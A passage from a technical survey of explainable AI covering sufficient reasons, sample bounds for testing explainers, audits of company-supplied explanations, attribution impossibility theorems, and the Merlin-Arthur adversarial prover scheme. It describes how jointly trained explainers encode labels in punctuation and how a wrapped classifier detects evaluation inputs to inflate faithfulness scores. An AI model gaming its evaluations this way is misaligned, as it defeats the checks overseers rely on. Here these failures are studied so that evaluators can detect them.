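Another approach is to choose a model that is easy to explain. The alarm rule is a linear threshold model, in which the alarm sounds when a1 + a2 + 2·a3 is at least 2. In (1,1,1) the total is 4, which is 2 above the threshold. Letting a1 or a2 vary can lower the total by 1 each, and letting a3 vary can lower it by 2. If we free the inputs with the smallest effect first, a1 and a2 use up the margin, leaving {a3 = 1} as the smallest sufficient reason.

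*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2026) extended this idea to models that run a separate small network on each input and add up the results. A checking program bounds the worst drop that each small network can cause, which makes the inputs easy to sort. A binary search then finds the cut-off, and the number of checks of the whole model grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. On a breast cancer dataset, the method's explanations named 4 inputs on average and took 36 seconds, while leaving out inputs one by one gave about 16 inputs and took more than ten minutes. On the HELOC credit dataset, the method was slower than the best alternative (318 seconds against 250), but its explanations were shorter (5.6 inputs against 9.5).

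In the same experiments, when 1,000 evenly spaced test values replaced each formal check, explanations on two credit datasets took only five to seven seconds, but just 31% and 25% of them were sufficient. The samples had missed narrow dips in the small networks' outputs.

Additive models cannot represent team rules in which the effect of one agent's signal depends on another's, such as "the alarm sounds if exactly one of agents 1 and 2 signals".

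### Training a network to name its own reasons

The explainers described so far are fixed algorithms. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan and colleagues trained networks to produce a class and a sufficient reason together. Each training image passes through the network twice. The first pass gives a class and a set of pixels. Before the second pass, the training program keeps these pixels and alters the others by randomizing them, setting them to a fixed value, or searching for the most damaging change within ε. Training penalizes the network if the class changes and for selecting many pixels.

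The resulting explanations take almost no computation to produce. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, an explanation from a standard-sized network took about a ten-thousandth of a second and used 0.46% of the pixels. Anchors needed two minutes and 20% of the pixels. But only 81% of the learned explanations survived a search for damaging changes, compared with 89% of the anchors, and the training lowered the network's accuracy by 4.7 percentage points. On the digits, the learned explanations used 1.4% of the pixels and 99.3% of them survived the search, while accuracy rose slightly.

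Such a search can fail to refute an explanation without proving it correct, since a better search might have succeeded. A checking program could supply the proof for each explanation separately, and it would need only one check to confirm a set that the network proposes, rather than one per pixel. The guarantee would then hold regardless of how the explainer was trained. However, these programs still can't handle the largest models, for which the only available evidence is the percentage of explanations that pass a test.

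### What a sample can guarantee

Such a percentage can have its own guarantee. For a fixed explainer, an evaluator draws a random case and gets its explanation, then draws a second case of which the explanation is also true. The score is 1 if the system gives both cases the same output and 0 otherwise. The expected score, μ, is global sufficiency as Dasgupta and colleagues define it. Their estimator needed so much data because it relied on matching cases appearing in the sample by chance. An evaluator with a simulator can often generate them.

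Let M be the mean of n independent scores Z, each between 0 and 1. For any t > 0, Markov's inequality gives

Pr( M − μ ≥ ε ) ≤ exp(−t·n·ε) · ( E[ exp(t·(Z − μ)) ] )^n.

Hoeffding's lemma bounds the expectation on the right by exp(t²/8), whatever the distribution of the scores. The bound is tightest at t = 4ε, where it becomes exp(−2nε²). Errors in the other direction have the same bound, so

Pr( |M − μ| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

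To keep this probability below δ, the evaluator needs

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, that is 3.689/0.0002, or about 18,400 cases. For an error of 0.1, 185 are enough.

The number of agents does not appear in the formula, because each case yields one score between 0 and 1 regardless of how many agents the explanation concerns. More agents make each simulated case slower to run but do not increase the number of cases required. If all inputs are equally likely, computing exactly how often a network keeps its output when certain inputs are fixed is the #P-complete problem from the table, but a sample gives the answer to within 0.01 in minutes.

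The formula requires that nobody used the sample to choose the explainer. Suppose a thousand explainers are all right half the time, independently of one another, and an evaluator tests each on 20 cases. There is then a 72% chance that at least one of them scores 17 or more. If the evaluator reports the winner's score, it is an artefact of the selection. To cover all the candidates at once, the error probability has to be divided among them. With K candidates, the requirement becomes

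n ≥ ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²).

For a million candidates, this is about 87,500 cases, which is still manageable. But training a neural network means choosing among all possible settings of its parameters. A million parameters of 32 bits each allow 2^32,000,000 settings, and the formula then gives 110 billion cases. There are tighter bounds for trained models, but it is simplest to test the finished explainer on fresh data, for which 18,400 cases are again enough. If the developers change the explainer in response to the result, they need another fresh sample.

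An explainer's average accuracy does not show how accurate it is in rare joint states. Suppose each of five agents has a faulty sensor on one night in a hundred, independently of the others. All five fail together on one night in ten billion. An explainer that is always wrong on such nights would almost certainly make no errors in a sample of 18,400 cases. An error-free sample of that size shows, with 95% confidence, only that errors occur less often than about once in 6,100 cases. To lower that limit to one in a million, the evaluator would need three million cases without an error. If one kind of emergency matters most, simulating it directly and estimating a separate average for it needs fewer cases, but the evaluator can do this only for emergencies that somebody has thought of.

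### When the explanation comes from an interested party

Evaluating a system is easier for someone who can run it at will than for an outsider. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers a company that uses a model to screen job applications and has an interest in making its decisions look fair. The applicants can pool what they received, but that includes only their own data, the decisions and the explanations.

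Each explanation has a region around the applicant's case and a simple rule meant to match the model within that region. For an anchor, the region is a box and the rule assigns the same class to every case in it. The *local loss* is the probability that the rule and the model disagree on a random case from the region. The auditor picks a tolerance γ, say 0.1, and wants to estimate the share of cases whose local loss is at least γ.

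Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove lower and upper bounds on how many cases an auditor needs to check explanations. The number depends mainly on the share of the population that falls within the smallest region an explanation covers. An auditor can learn whether an explanation is right only from other cases inside its region, so if the region holds one case in a thousand, the auditor needs about a thousand cases to expect to see one. If there are 50 independent inputs and the region restricts each to half its range, it holds 2^−50 of the population, and the auditor needs about a million billion cases. Explanations of high-dimensional data often have regions this small or smaller. A dishonest provider can also shrink the regions deliberately, in the extreme to one that contains only the applicant, where the explanation has a local loss of zero but explains nothing.

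They conclude that groups of users cannot audit such explanations and that an auditor needs more access to the model. The bounds apply only to auditors who receive random cases. In the previous calculation, 18,400 cases were enough because the auditor could choose inputs within a region and run the model on them.

Companies often refuse that access because the model is valuable. Cryptography can partly solve this problem. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a prover establish a statement that depends on secret information without revealing the secret (UN, 2023). *ExpProof* (2025) applies such proofs to LIME, a method that runs the model on variations of a case and fits a simple linear model to the results. The company first publishes a *commitment*, a short string that fixes the model's weights and the random numbers without disclosing them. With each decision, it then supplies the output, the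 explanation and a proof that both came from the committed weights by the declared procedure.

Completeness is perfect, meaning that an honest company's proof passes with probability 1 for every input, every set of weights and every configuration of LIME. Soundness holds in a strong form called *knowledge soundness*, meaning that a company whose proof passes must know weights and random numbers that fit the commitment and lead to the stated output and explanation, except with negligible probability. Knowledge soundness and the secrecy of the weights both carry over from Halo2, an existing proof system, and therefore rest on its cryptographic assumptions.

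The proof shows that the company computed the explanation by the declared procedure. It does not show that the explanation is faithful or that the decision was right. If LIME fits the model badly around some case, the company can still prove that it computed the fit correctly. It could also have trained the model so that LIME produces flattering results. In the alarm team, a proof that the declared procedure returned "agent 3 raised it" would be valid on both nights, although disconnecting agent 3 stops the alarm on only one of them.

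### What attributions cannot reveal

LIME's explanation is an *attribution*, which assigns a number to each input. Some limits on attributions remain even if everyone is honest and computation is unlimited. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau and colleagues consider methods that are "complete" and linear. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. This sense of the word is unrelated to coverage or to a verifier's completeness. A method is linear if its attribution for the sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. Shapley values have both properties.

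The problem arises even in a model with a single input. Suppose a sensor's readings are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the current reading is 0.5. One model outputs the reading x, and another outputs 1 − x. Both output 0.5, which is also each model's average output, so a complete method must give the reading an attribution of 0 in both cases. Yet a slightly higher reading would raise the first output and lower the second. Adding 1 to the first model's output for all readings above 0.75 raises its average by 0.25 and changes the attribution at 0.5 to −0.25, even though the model is unchanged near 0.5.

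Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any attribution and any behaviour near the current input, there is a model that has both. Someone who sees only the attribution therefore cannot do better than random guessing at questions such as whether a higher income would have helped an applicant.

The theorem applies only to classes of models rich enough to behave one way near the input and another way far from it, which includes neural networks but not linear models. For a linear model with one input, the attribution reveals the direction of the effect unless the reading is exactly average. The theorem also limits only what can be inferred from the attribution alone. Anyone who can run the model can raise the reading slightly and see how the output changes. Nor does the theorem apply to sufficient reasons, because their definition refers to the model's outputs on other inputs.

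*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single inputs can fail even for very simple functions with only one group of correlated inputs, and that attributions to groups of inputs can succeed in those cases. Group attributions suit the alarm in (1,1,0), where the signals of agents 1 and 2 matter only as a pair.

Correlated inputs also make rankings of inputs unstable when a model is retrained. Suppose two smoke detectors in the same room always agree. One training run may produce a model that relies on the first detector, and the next may produce an equally accurate model that relies on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a four-line proof, checked in Lean, that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete in this situation. A faithful ranking puts the detector the model relies on first, so it differs between the two models. A stable ranking is the same for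 both, and a complete ranking always places one detector above the other. A ranking that leaves the detectors tied avoids the contradiction, but it doesn't show which one the current model uses.

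## Why can an explainer and a predictor trained together explain nothing?

Formal proofs require too much computation for large networks, and auditors need access that companies often refuse. Some researchers therefore build systems that must base their answer on the explanation. In *cooperative rationalization*, an explainer network called the *selector* picks a small part of the input as the learned explanation, and a second network, the *predictor*, answers from that part alone. However accurately the predictor can tell from six words of a review whether the reviewer liked a beer, those words may not contain the reason.

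### How the two networks learn

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced the method for text in 2016. In each round of training, the selector reads the whole text X and assigns each word a probability. The program uses these probabilities to draw a mask M, with a 1 for each word it keeps and a 0 for each word it hides, and sends the masked text Z = M ∘ X to the predictor, which assigns a probability to each label. Training adjusts both networks to raise the probability of the correct label, and it penalises the selector for keeping many words or scattered ones. The training data doesn't mark which words the selector should keep.

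If Y is the correct label and p̂ is the predictor's probability, the two networks together minimise

E[ −log p̂(Y | Z) ].

This is connected to *mutual information*, I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z), which measures how much knowing Z reduces the uncertainty H about the label Y. For any selector, the loss equals H(Y | Z) plus a penalty for the difference between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones. The penalty is never negative and is zero for a perfect predictor, so the lowest achievable loss is H(Y | Z). The selector can't change H(Y), so it minimises this loss by maximising the mutual information. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) made mutual information the explicit goal. Its method, L2X, also fixes the number of features the selector may keep.

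The formula has a loophole because Z includes the words the selector kept but also shows which words it kept, and that choice can itself carry information.

### A full stop for yes, a comma for no

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, describe how the two networks can exploit this. Suppose every review contains at least one full stop and one comma. The selector classifies the review, then keeps a full stop if the review is positive and a comma if it is negative. The predictor learns to answer "positive" to a full stop and "negative" to a comma. If the selector classifies every review correctly, the predictor is always right. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, H(Y) is 1 bit and H(Y | Z) is 0, so no other selection can have a lower loss. One punctuation mark also satisfies any limit on length. But negative reviews contain full stops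 too, so a full stop is no reason to call a review positive. Yu, Chang and colleagues call this failure *degeneration*.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proved that the objective rewards such codes. If the input determines the label, there are at least as many input features as labels, and the penalty grows with every feature kept, then the optimal selector keeps at most one feature per case. For the alarm team, the selector could show agent 1's signal whenever the alarm sounds and nothing when the alarm is silent. In the state (0,0,1), the explanation would then be "agent 1 was silent", and the predictor would correctly conclude from it that the alarm is sounding.

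High accuracy shows that someone who knows how the selector chooses words can recover the label from its selections. This is close to what Dasgupta and colleagues measure as consistency, with the predictor as the listener. High accuracy doesn't show sufficiency, which would mean that the selected words indicate the label in a randomly chosen review that contains them. It also doesn't show that the selector used those words to work out the label. Testing the predictor on new reviews wouldn't help, because the comma code would pass that test too.

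Supporters of the method also cite "certification of exclusion", the guarantee that words left out of the selection cannot contribute to the prediction. This holds for the predictor once the selection is fixed, but not for the whole system. Changing "lovely" to "awful" in a review may make the selector choose a comma instead of a full stop and so reverse the prediction, even though it never selected either word.

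Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *FR*, tested whether training would remove a code they had planted in the selector. They first trained the selector to keep or drop the first word of a beer review according to the label. They then trained it together with a new predictor to judge the beer's palate, or how it feels in the mouth. They scored the selected words against words that human annotators had marked, using F1. This score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of selected words that the annotators had marked with the share of marked words that the selector found.

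| Success of the planted code before joint training | Final accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 63.1% | 87.2% | 43.9 |
| 66.6% | 83.9% | 42.7 |
| 71.3% | 84.1% | 10.8 |
| 75.5% | 87.6% | 8.8 |

The most accurate system in the table had the worst selections, with an F1 of 8.8. F1 measures agreement with people, not faithfulness, so a low score could mean only that the system's selections differ from the ones people would make. But the same method scored 65.5 without a planted code, which makes the drop hard to explain that way.

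Codes can also develop when nobody plants them. Yu, Chang and colleagues also gave the selector the label that a separate classifier had predicted from the full text. Accuracy at judging a beer's appearance from 10% of the words in a review rose from 82.1% to 87.1%, close to the 87.6% of a classifier that reads the full text, but the share of selected words that annotators had marked fell from 86% to 68%.

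### When the predictor adapts to a poor selector

In degeneration, training succeeds at the wrong objective. Training can also get stuck before it reaches the optimum, which Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, call *interlocking*. Their example is a text with two sentences, of which sentence 1 is more informative. These are the losses for both networks (lower is better):

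| | Predictor specialises in sentence 1 | Predictor specialises in sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

Suppose the selector starts by picking sentence 2 and the predictor has learned to use it. The loss rises from 2 to 10 if only the selector changes, and to 20 if only the predictor changes, so this is an equilibrium, although both networks would do better with sentence 1.

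Changing the selector gradually doesn't help. If it picks sentence 1 with probability π, the loss is 20 − 19π with a predictor that specialises in sentence 1 and 2 + 8π with one that specialises in sentence 2. Even if the predictor always switches immediately to the better specialisation, the loss climbs from 2 at π = 0 to 7.3 at π = 2/3 before it falls to 1 at π = 1. Yu, Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss has this concave shape in general. For a fixed predictor, the loss is linear in the selector's probabilities, and the minimum of several linear functions is concave, so the loss can have a separate low point at each extreme.

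One experiment induced interlocking by training the predictor on only the first sentence of each beer review before joint training began. The first sentence usually describes the beer's appearance, whereas the task was to judge its aroma. With 10 rounds of this pretraining, the final system had an F1 of 61.5 and an accuracy of 82.6%. With 20 rounds, F1 was 11.0 and accuracy was 76.8%, and the selector picked the first sentence in 80.5% of reviews, although annotators had marked the reason there in only 0.5%. When the task was to judge palate, the selector picked the first sentence in every review after 20 rounds of pretraining.

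Here, the selected sentence can be real evidence rather than a code. Drinkers who like a beer's looks often like its taste, so a sentence about its appearance is evidence of its taste, but weaker evidence than a sentence about the taste itself. Relying on it makes predictions less accurate, which gives developers at least some warning.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues address this by adding a second predictor, which receives the whole text with each sentence weighted by the probability the selector assigns it. The selector learns through this second predictor, and training penalises disagreement between the two predictors. Because no sentence disappears entirely, neither network has to switch without the other. After 20 rounds of one-sided training, this method raised F1 for aroma from 11.0 to 46.3, but F1 for palate stayed at 0.6.

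In another test, they added a comma or a full stop to the start of each review so that the mark matched the label 80% of the time. The standard system then selected the first sentence in 99.9% of reviews when judging aroma, with an F1 of 3.4 and an accuracy of 83.3%. The repaired system reached an F1 of 53.2.

### How selection can create a clue that the data lack

In that test, the experimenters had put the misleading clue into the data. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, argue that the selector can create one in clean data. Suppose half the reviews are positive and every review contains a full stop, so a full stop carries no information about the label. An untrained selector might, by chance, keep the full stop in 30% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones. Of the full stops that reach the predictor, 75% come from positive reviews. The predictor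 learns to treat a full stop as a sign of a positive review, which rewards the selector for keeping even more of them in positive reviews, so a small chance difference can grow into the punctuation code. In symbols, the label Y is independent of the selected text Z in the original data, Pr(Y | Z) = Pr(Y), but not once a particular selector g chooses the text, Pr(Y | Z, g) ≠ Pr(Y).

Their experiment supports this less directly than the argument suggests. They trained a selector only to keep about 10% of each review, with no reward for accuracy, so its choices were effectively random. A predictor trained on these snippets judged aroma correctly in about 95% of the training reviews. A predictor trained on full texts was right only about 58% of the time on the same snippets. Liu, Niu and colleagues conclude that the snippets contained little real sentiment and that the first predictor had learned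 accidental patterns.

But the 95% did not carry over to new reviews. It would have if selection had created a stable clue, whereas a predictor that had memorised its training snippets would produce the result observed. The 58% may also underestimate how much information the snippets contain, because the full-text predictor had not been trained on fragments. Yu, Chang and colleagues had found that a classifier trained on a random tenth of each review judged appearance correctly in 65.7% of test cases.

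An adversarial selector provides more convincing evidence. It often made the standard system's predictor give the opposite answer by choosing other parts of the same review. Training the predictor to resist this selector raised F1 for appearance from 48.8 to 57.8.

### Checking what the selector leaves out

A selector that encodes the label in punctuation leaves every informative word unselected. Yu, Chang and colleagues therefore added a *complement predictor*, which tries to predict the label from the words the selector left out. Training rewards the selector if the main predictor succeeds and the complement predictor does worse by at least a set margin. The original game resembles the keeping test for explanations, and this *complement control* adds a version of the removal test.

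They prove that a selection is a global optimum of the new objective if it meets three conditions: it predicts the label as well as the full text does, the remaining words predict the label worse by the margin, and the selection is short and mostly unbroken. They assume that both predictors are as good as possible, and they don't prove that training reaches the optimum or that any selection meets all three conditions. For example, a short selection can't remove all the evidence from a long review that repeats its verdict in every sentence.

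On short passages about appearance, the selector that knew the predicted label left almost all the evidence in the words it did not select. The complement predictor, which received only those words, was right 85.8% of the time, compared with 87.0% for the main predictor. Complement control reduced these figures to 73.6% and 85.3%, but the unselected words still contained much of the evidence, since a predictor that received no words scored 51.3%. On questions from a forum about the Ubuntu operating system, where informative words are plentiful, the unselected words remained nearly as useful as the selected ones even with complement control (48.4 against 48.6 on a ranking score).

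Later results were mixed. Yu, Zhang and colleagues compared complement control with the original method on full reviews. Complement control had a slightly higher F1 for aroma (66.7 against 65.9), a slightly lower F1 for palate (50.3 against 51.0) and a clearly lower F1 for appearance (68.2 against 72.8).

### Sharing an encoder

Liu, Wang and colleagues noticed that the predictor learns faster than the selector, so it adapts to poor selections before the selector has improved. The original method worked best when they slowed the predictor's learning rate to about a fifth of the selector's. Their fix has both networks share an *encoder*, the part that turns words into internal representations. Because the encoder also processes full texts for the selector, the predictor should be less likely to adapt to meaningless fragments.

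Their supporting theorem states that, at the ideal optimum, the predictor gives the same output for any two selections made up only of uninformative words. A punctuation code would then be impossible, because the predictor would give the same output for a comma and a full stop. But the proof infers that two internal representations are equal because they lead to the same selection, and different representations can also lead to the same selection. A sufficiently flexible encoder could process full reviews normally and still represent a lone full stop as positive and a lone comma as negative. The code would then be optimal despite the shared encoder.

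The experiments are more encouraging than the proof. With the strongest planted code, the shared encoder achieved an F1 of 51.0, compared with 8.8 for separate encoders. After 20 rounds of one-sided training on first sentences, it scored 52.9 for palate, where both the original method and the repair by Yu, Zhang and colleagues had scored 0.6. But without a planted code it scored 67.0, so the code still lowered its score. A shared encoder makes codes less likely to survive training but does not rule them out.

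### An evaluator that never learned the code

Testing a finished system for codes is hard. A new predictor trained on the selections would learn the code again. A predictor trained on full texts has not been trained on inputs with most of their features missing, so its outputs on them may be unreliable. Jethani and colleagues instead train an evaluator, EVAL-X, on random subsets of features. For each training case, they hide each feature with probability 1/2, regardless of what the case contains. The choice of features then carries no information about the label, so the evaluator can learn only from their values. With perfect training, it would give the true probability of each label for any set of visible features.

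They used the same idea to train a new explainer, REAL-X, whose predictor also learns only from random subsets. The table compares it with L2X and another jointly trained method, INVASE, on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits.

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same selections |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

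L2X identified the digit from the position of a single pixel, and an evaluator not trained on this code did little better than chance. A low EVAL-X score can also have other causes. INVASE seems to have trained poorly and selected much the same pixels for every digit. REAL-X's predictor and EVAL-X have the same training objective but differ by seven points, and the reason may be that REAL-X's selector found pixels whose usefulness its own predictor overestimates.

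Jointly trained selectors also tend to omit variables that determine which other variables matter, and random subsets help with this too. In a medical example from Jethani and colleagues, a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts a patient's risk of dying. A selector can give the predictor the scan in some cases and the X-ray in others, but never the blood test. This doesn't make the predictor less accurate, because the choice of image already reveals the blood result. In three artificial datasets with such a variable, REAL-X always selected it, whereas L2X did so in 24% to 62% of cases. However, up to 11% of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with at most 3% for INVASE.

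### Codes that pass the test

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that an explainer can also satisfy EVAL-X with a code. They trained a classifier on film reviews and gave the explainer only the review and the predicted label. The explainer listed the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data. This is encoding by their definition, because the explanation depends on the classifier only through its prediction.

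The classifier was 92.5% accurate. EVAL-X was 61.5% accurate when given one listed word and 77.6% when given five, drops large enough to raise suspicion. With ten words it was 83.7% accurate, within the 10% drop that Hsia and colleagues allowed, and with a hundred it was 92.4% accurate. Somebody with access to EVAL-X needs only one word, because they can search the review for one that makes it give the desired answer.

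This shows that EVAL-X doesn't test faithfulness to a particular classifier. It correctly treats words such as "wonderful" as evidence of a positive review, whether or not the classifier relied on them. Tests that keep or remove the selected words and then run the original classifier can also be gamed. Hsia and colleagues wrapped a classifier in a program that detects when the input contains only the selected words, or only the rest, and gives the answers that score best. On film reviews, the wrapper raised the summed score of the two tests for randomly highlighted words from −0.05 to 0.77, out of a maximum of 1, while the best method without the wrapper scored 0.37.

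In 2024, Puli and colleagues proposed a formal definition of encoding that doesn't depend on how the explainer works. An explanation encodes if, for some selection,

Pr( Y | the selected values, and the explainer selected them ) ≠ Pr( Y | the selected values ).

In the punctuation code, the left side is 1 and the right side is 1/2. The definition also applies to typical words. A mixed review may contain both "wonderful" and "dull". If the explainer shows "wonderful" only when the prediction is positive, its choice reveals more about the prediction than the word itself does, because the explainer has hidden the opposing evidence.

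The alarm team shows why a good EVAL-X score cannot replace this comparison. Suppose again that all eight states are equally likely. One explainer always reports agent 3's signal. It encodes nothing, since its choice never varies, and an ideal evaluator given only the reported signal is right in seven of the eight states. Another explainer, the one that had perfect consistency, reports "agent 1 signalled" when agents 1 and 2 both signal, and otherwise reports agent 3's signal. The evaluator is now right in all eight states, and the average probability it assigns to the true output rises from 0.81 to 0.84. Yet the second explainer encodes, because an alarm occurs in 75% of the states where agent 1 signals, but in every state where the explainer reports that signal.

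## Does adding an adversarial agent yield a guarantee?

A punctuation code survives joint training because giving it up would not improve either network's score. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang et al., 2019) adds a third network whose score improves when it exploits such codes. The method looks for evidence for each class separately, such as the pros and cons in a product review. For the class "positive", a cooperative selector picks words from positive reviews, and an adversarial selector picks words from negative ones. A predictor sees only the picked words and estimates the probability that they came from a positive review. Both selectors are trained to raise this probability, so the adversarial selector scores well when it makes negative reviews look positive. Another three networks do the same for "negative".

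Suppose the two classes are equally common, every review contains a full stop, and "lovely" appears in 30% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones. If the cooperative selector shows full stops, the adversary can show them just as often, so they give the predictor no information about the class. If the cooperative selector shows "lovely" wherever it can, the adversary can show it only in the 5% of negative reviews that contain it. When the predictor receives "lovely", the probability that the review is positive is then 30/35, or about 86%.

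Chang and colleagues prove this in general for a simplified setting. Let p be the share of positive reviews in which the cooperative selector shows a given word, and Q the share of negative reviews that contain it. The adversary's best reply is to show the word in a share min(p, Q) of negative reviews. Given that reply, the cooperative selector does best with words that are more common in positive reviews than in negative ones. Among these, it picks the set that reveals the most about the class within the length limit.

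The proof assumes that words occur independently of one another within each class, and that the selectors decide on each word separately. Real reviews violate the first assumption, for example when "not" comes before "lovely". The theorem also applies only to optimal players, so it doesn't establish how informative the words are when trained networks fall short of the optimum. It covers two classes, and Chang and colleagues left a guarantee for more classes to future work.

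In their experiments with beer reviews, the game improved agreement with human annotators for appearance (an F1 of 59.9, against 56.2 for the original two-network method) and for palate (50.9 against 47.5). For aroma, agreement was much lower (40.1 against 57.3). One likely reason is that the passages annotators marked for aroma often mix praise and criticism, whereas this method looks for one-sided evidence.

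### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

Wäldchen and colleagues wanted a bound that holds for imperfect players and correlated features. They named their three agents after a type of interactive proof. Two of the agents are provers, who know the true class of the input. *Merlin*, the cooperative prover, selects a part of the input that should lead the verifier, *Arthur*, to the true class. *Morgana*, the adversarial prover, selects a part of the same input that should lead Arthur to the wrong class. Arthur receives one selection at a time without knowing who sent it, and either names a class or answers "don't know".

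The "don't know" answer makes a code useless. Suppose Merlin and Arthur use the punctuation code, with a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative". Morgana can show Arthur a comma from a positive review and get the answer "negative". Arthur can protect itself only by answering "don't know" to both marks. Merlin then gains nothing from the code and has to find words that rarely occur in the other class.

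The completeness error ε_c is the share of cases in which Arthur fails to name the true class from Merlin's selection. The soundness error ε_s is the share in which Arthur names the wrong class from Morgana's selection. Each error is measured separately for the two classes, and the higher value is used. If Arthur always answered "don't know", the soundness error would be 0 and the completeness error would be 1.

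For training, let A_c(s) be the probability that Arthur gives to the true class c on seeing the selection s, and A_0(s) the probability it gives to "don't know". The losses are

Merlin's loss = −log A_c(s), where s is Merlin's selection,

Morgana's loss = −log( A_c(s) + A_0(s) ), where s is Morgana's selection,

Arthur's loss = (1 − γ) · Merlin's loss + γ · Morgana's loss.

Merlin minimises its own loss, Morgana maximises its own, and Arthur minimises the weighted sum of the two losses. In most of the experiments, γ was above 0.5, which favours soundness.

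The program first trains Arthur to classify complete inputs. Then, for each training case, each prover selects at most k features, such as pixels, and the program adjusts Arthur to lower its loss. If the provers are neural networks, the program adjusts them too. They can instead be optimisers, which need no training because they search for the best selection from scratch in each case. After each pass through the data, the program trains Arthur on complete inputs again.

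This training may not converge, but the guarantee doesn't require it to, because developers can stop at any point, freeze the agents and measure the two error rates on test data. By contrast, the theorem of Chang and colleagues holds only for optimal players.

### What a perfect adversary would prove

The simpler of the two main theorems keeps Merlin fixed and assumes the best possible Arthur and Morgana. Arthur *fails* on a case if it doesn't name the true class from Merlin's selection, or if Morgana can get it to name the wrong one. Define

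ε_M = min over Arthur, max over Morgana, of Pr( Arthur fails on x ).

Wäldchen and colleagues prove that Merlin's selections determine the class with certainty (a precision of 1) once at most a fraction ε_M of the cases are removed.

The proof starts by removing every case on which the best Arthur fails. Suppose that two remaining cases, x and y, belong to different classes, and that x also contains what Merlin selects from y. Arthur names y's class when it sees this selection, so Morgana could show Arthur the same selection from x and make it name the wrong class. Arthur would then fail on x, so x would already have been removed.

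In the alarm team, adding an adversary to the tests of jointly trained explainers penalises the code that raised an ideal evaluator's score. Suppose all eight states are equally likely and Merlin may report one signal. If Merlin always reports agent 3's signal, Arthur fails only in (1,1,0), where agent 3 is silent but the alarm sounds, so ε_M is 1/8. Now suppose Merlin uses the encoding explainer's code, reporting "agent 1 signalled" whenever agents 1 and 2 both signal, and agent 3's signal otherwise. Morgana can then mislead Arthur in two states, by reporting "agent 1 signalled" in (1,0,0), where the alarm is silent, and "agent 3 was silent" in (1,1,0), where it sounds. No other Arthur does better against this Merlin and Morgana, so ε_M rises to 1/4.

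If Merlin may report two signals, every state has a sufficient reason it can report, such as agents 1 and 2 both signalling. Morgana then has nothing to exploit, and ε_M is zero. Conversely, the theorem shows that if ε_M is zero, every selection is a sufficient reason on all inputs that can occur.

### Fish and fruit

A bound such as a precision of at least 1 − ε_M does not hold in all cases. Wäldchen and colleagues constructed a dataset of 14 images to show why. Class A has six images that each show a different single fish, and one image with six fruits. Class B has six images that each show a single fruit, and one image with all six fish.

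Merlin shows a fish for class A and a fruit for class B, and Arthur answers accordingly. This works for the 12 images with a single object and fails only for the two crowded images, so ε_M is 2/14, or 1/7. But each individual fish appears in exactly one image of each class, so a person who is shown a particular fish learns nothing about the class, and the precision is 0.5.

In a larger version with 99 fish and 99 fruits, both error rates fall to 1%, even though each feature is still useless on its own. The set of all fish indicates class A because the fish are spread over 99 images in that class but all appear in one image of class B, so Morgana can exploit a fish only in that one image.

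*Asymmetric feature correlation*, written κ, measures this effect. For a set of features F and one feature z in it, compare how often z occurs in each class, counting only the cases that contain something from F:

κ(z, F) = Pr( x contains z, if x is in the other class ) / Pr( x contains z, if x is in this class ).

For a fish and class A, the numerator is 1, because the only image in class B with any fish has all of them. The denominator is 1/6, so the ratio is 6. For a whole dataset, κ is the largest average ratio that any choice of class and set F can give. The average is taken over the cases in that class that contain a feature from F, using the feature with the largest ratio in each case. Here κ is 6, and in the larger version it is 99.

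The complement predictor of Yu, Chang and colleagues, a network that tries to classify what Merlin leaves out, has the same weakness. If Merlin shows the only fish in an image, the remainder is empty and the predictor has nothing to classify. The predictor succeeds only on the two crowded images.

### The bound for imperfect agents

A real Morgana may also overlook features that would fool Arthur. The *relative success rate*, α, compares the two provers. Consider the features with which Merlin convinces Arthur of some class, and look only at cases that contain at least one of them. Then

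α = Pr( Morgana convinces Arthur of the class, if x is outside it ) / Pr( Merlin convinces Arthur of the class, if x is in it ),

taking the class for which this is lower. Morgana doesn't have to be perfect. It only has to find Merlin's features about as reliably in the wrong class as Merlin finds them in the right one.

The main theorem of Wäldchen and colleagues states that the average precision of Merlin's selections is at least

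1 − ε_c − (κ/α) · ε_s / ( 1 − ε_c + (κ/α) · ε_s / B ),

where B is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller one.

With balanced classes (B = 1), the formula can be derived as follows. At least a share 1 − ε_c of a class contains a feature with which Merlin convinces Arthur. If Morgana were perfect, at most a share ε_s of the other class could contain such a feature, since Morgana would use it. For a case that contains any of these features, the odds of the wrong class are then at most ε_s/(1 − ε_c). Dividing this bound by α accounts for the cases a weaker Morgana would have missed. Multiplying it by κ accounts for the fact that a single feature can predict the class less well than the whole set. Converting the odds to a probability gives the fraction in the formula. The separate ε_c covers cases in which Arthur doesn't accept Merlin's selection.

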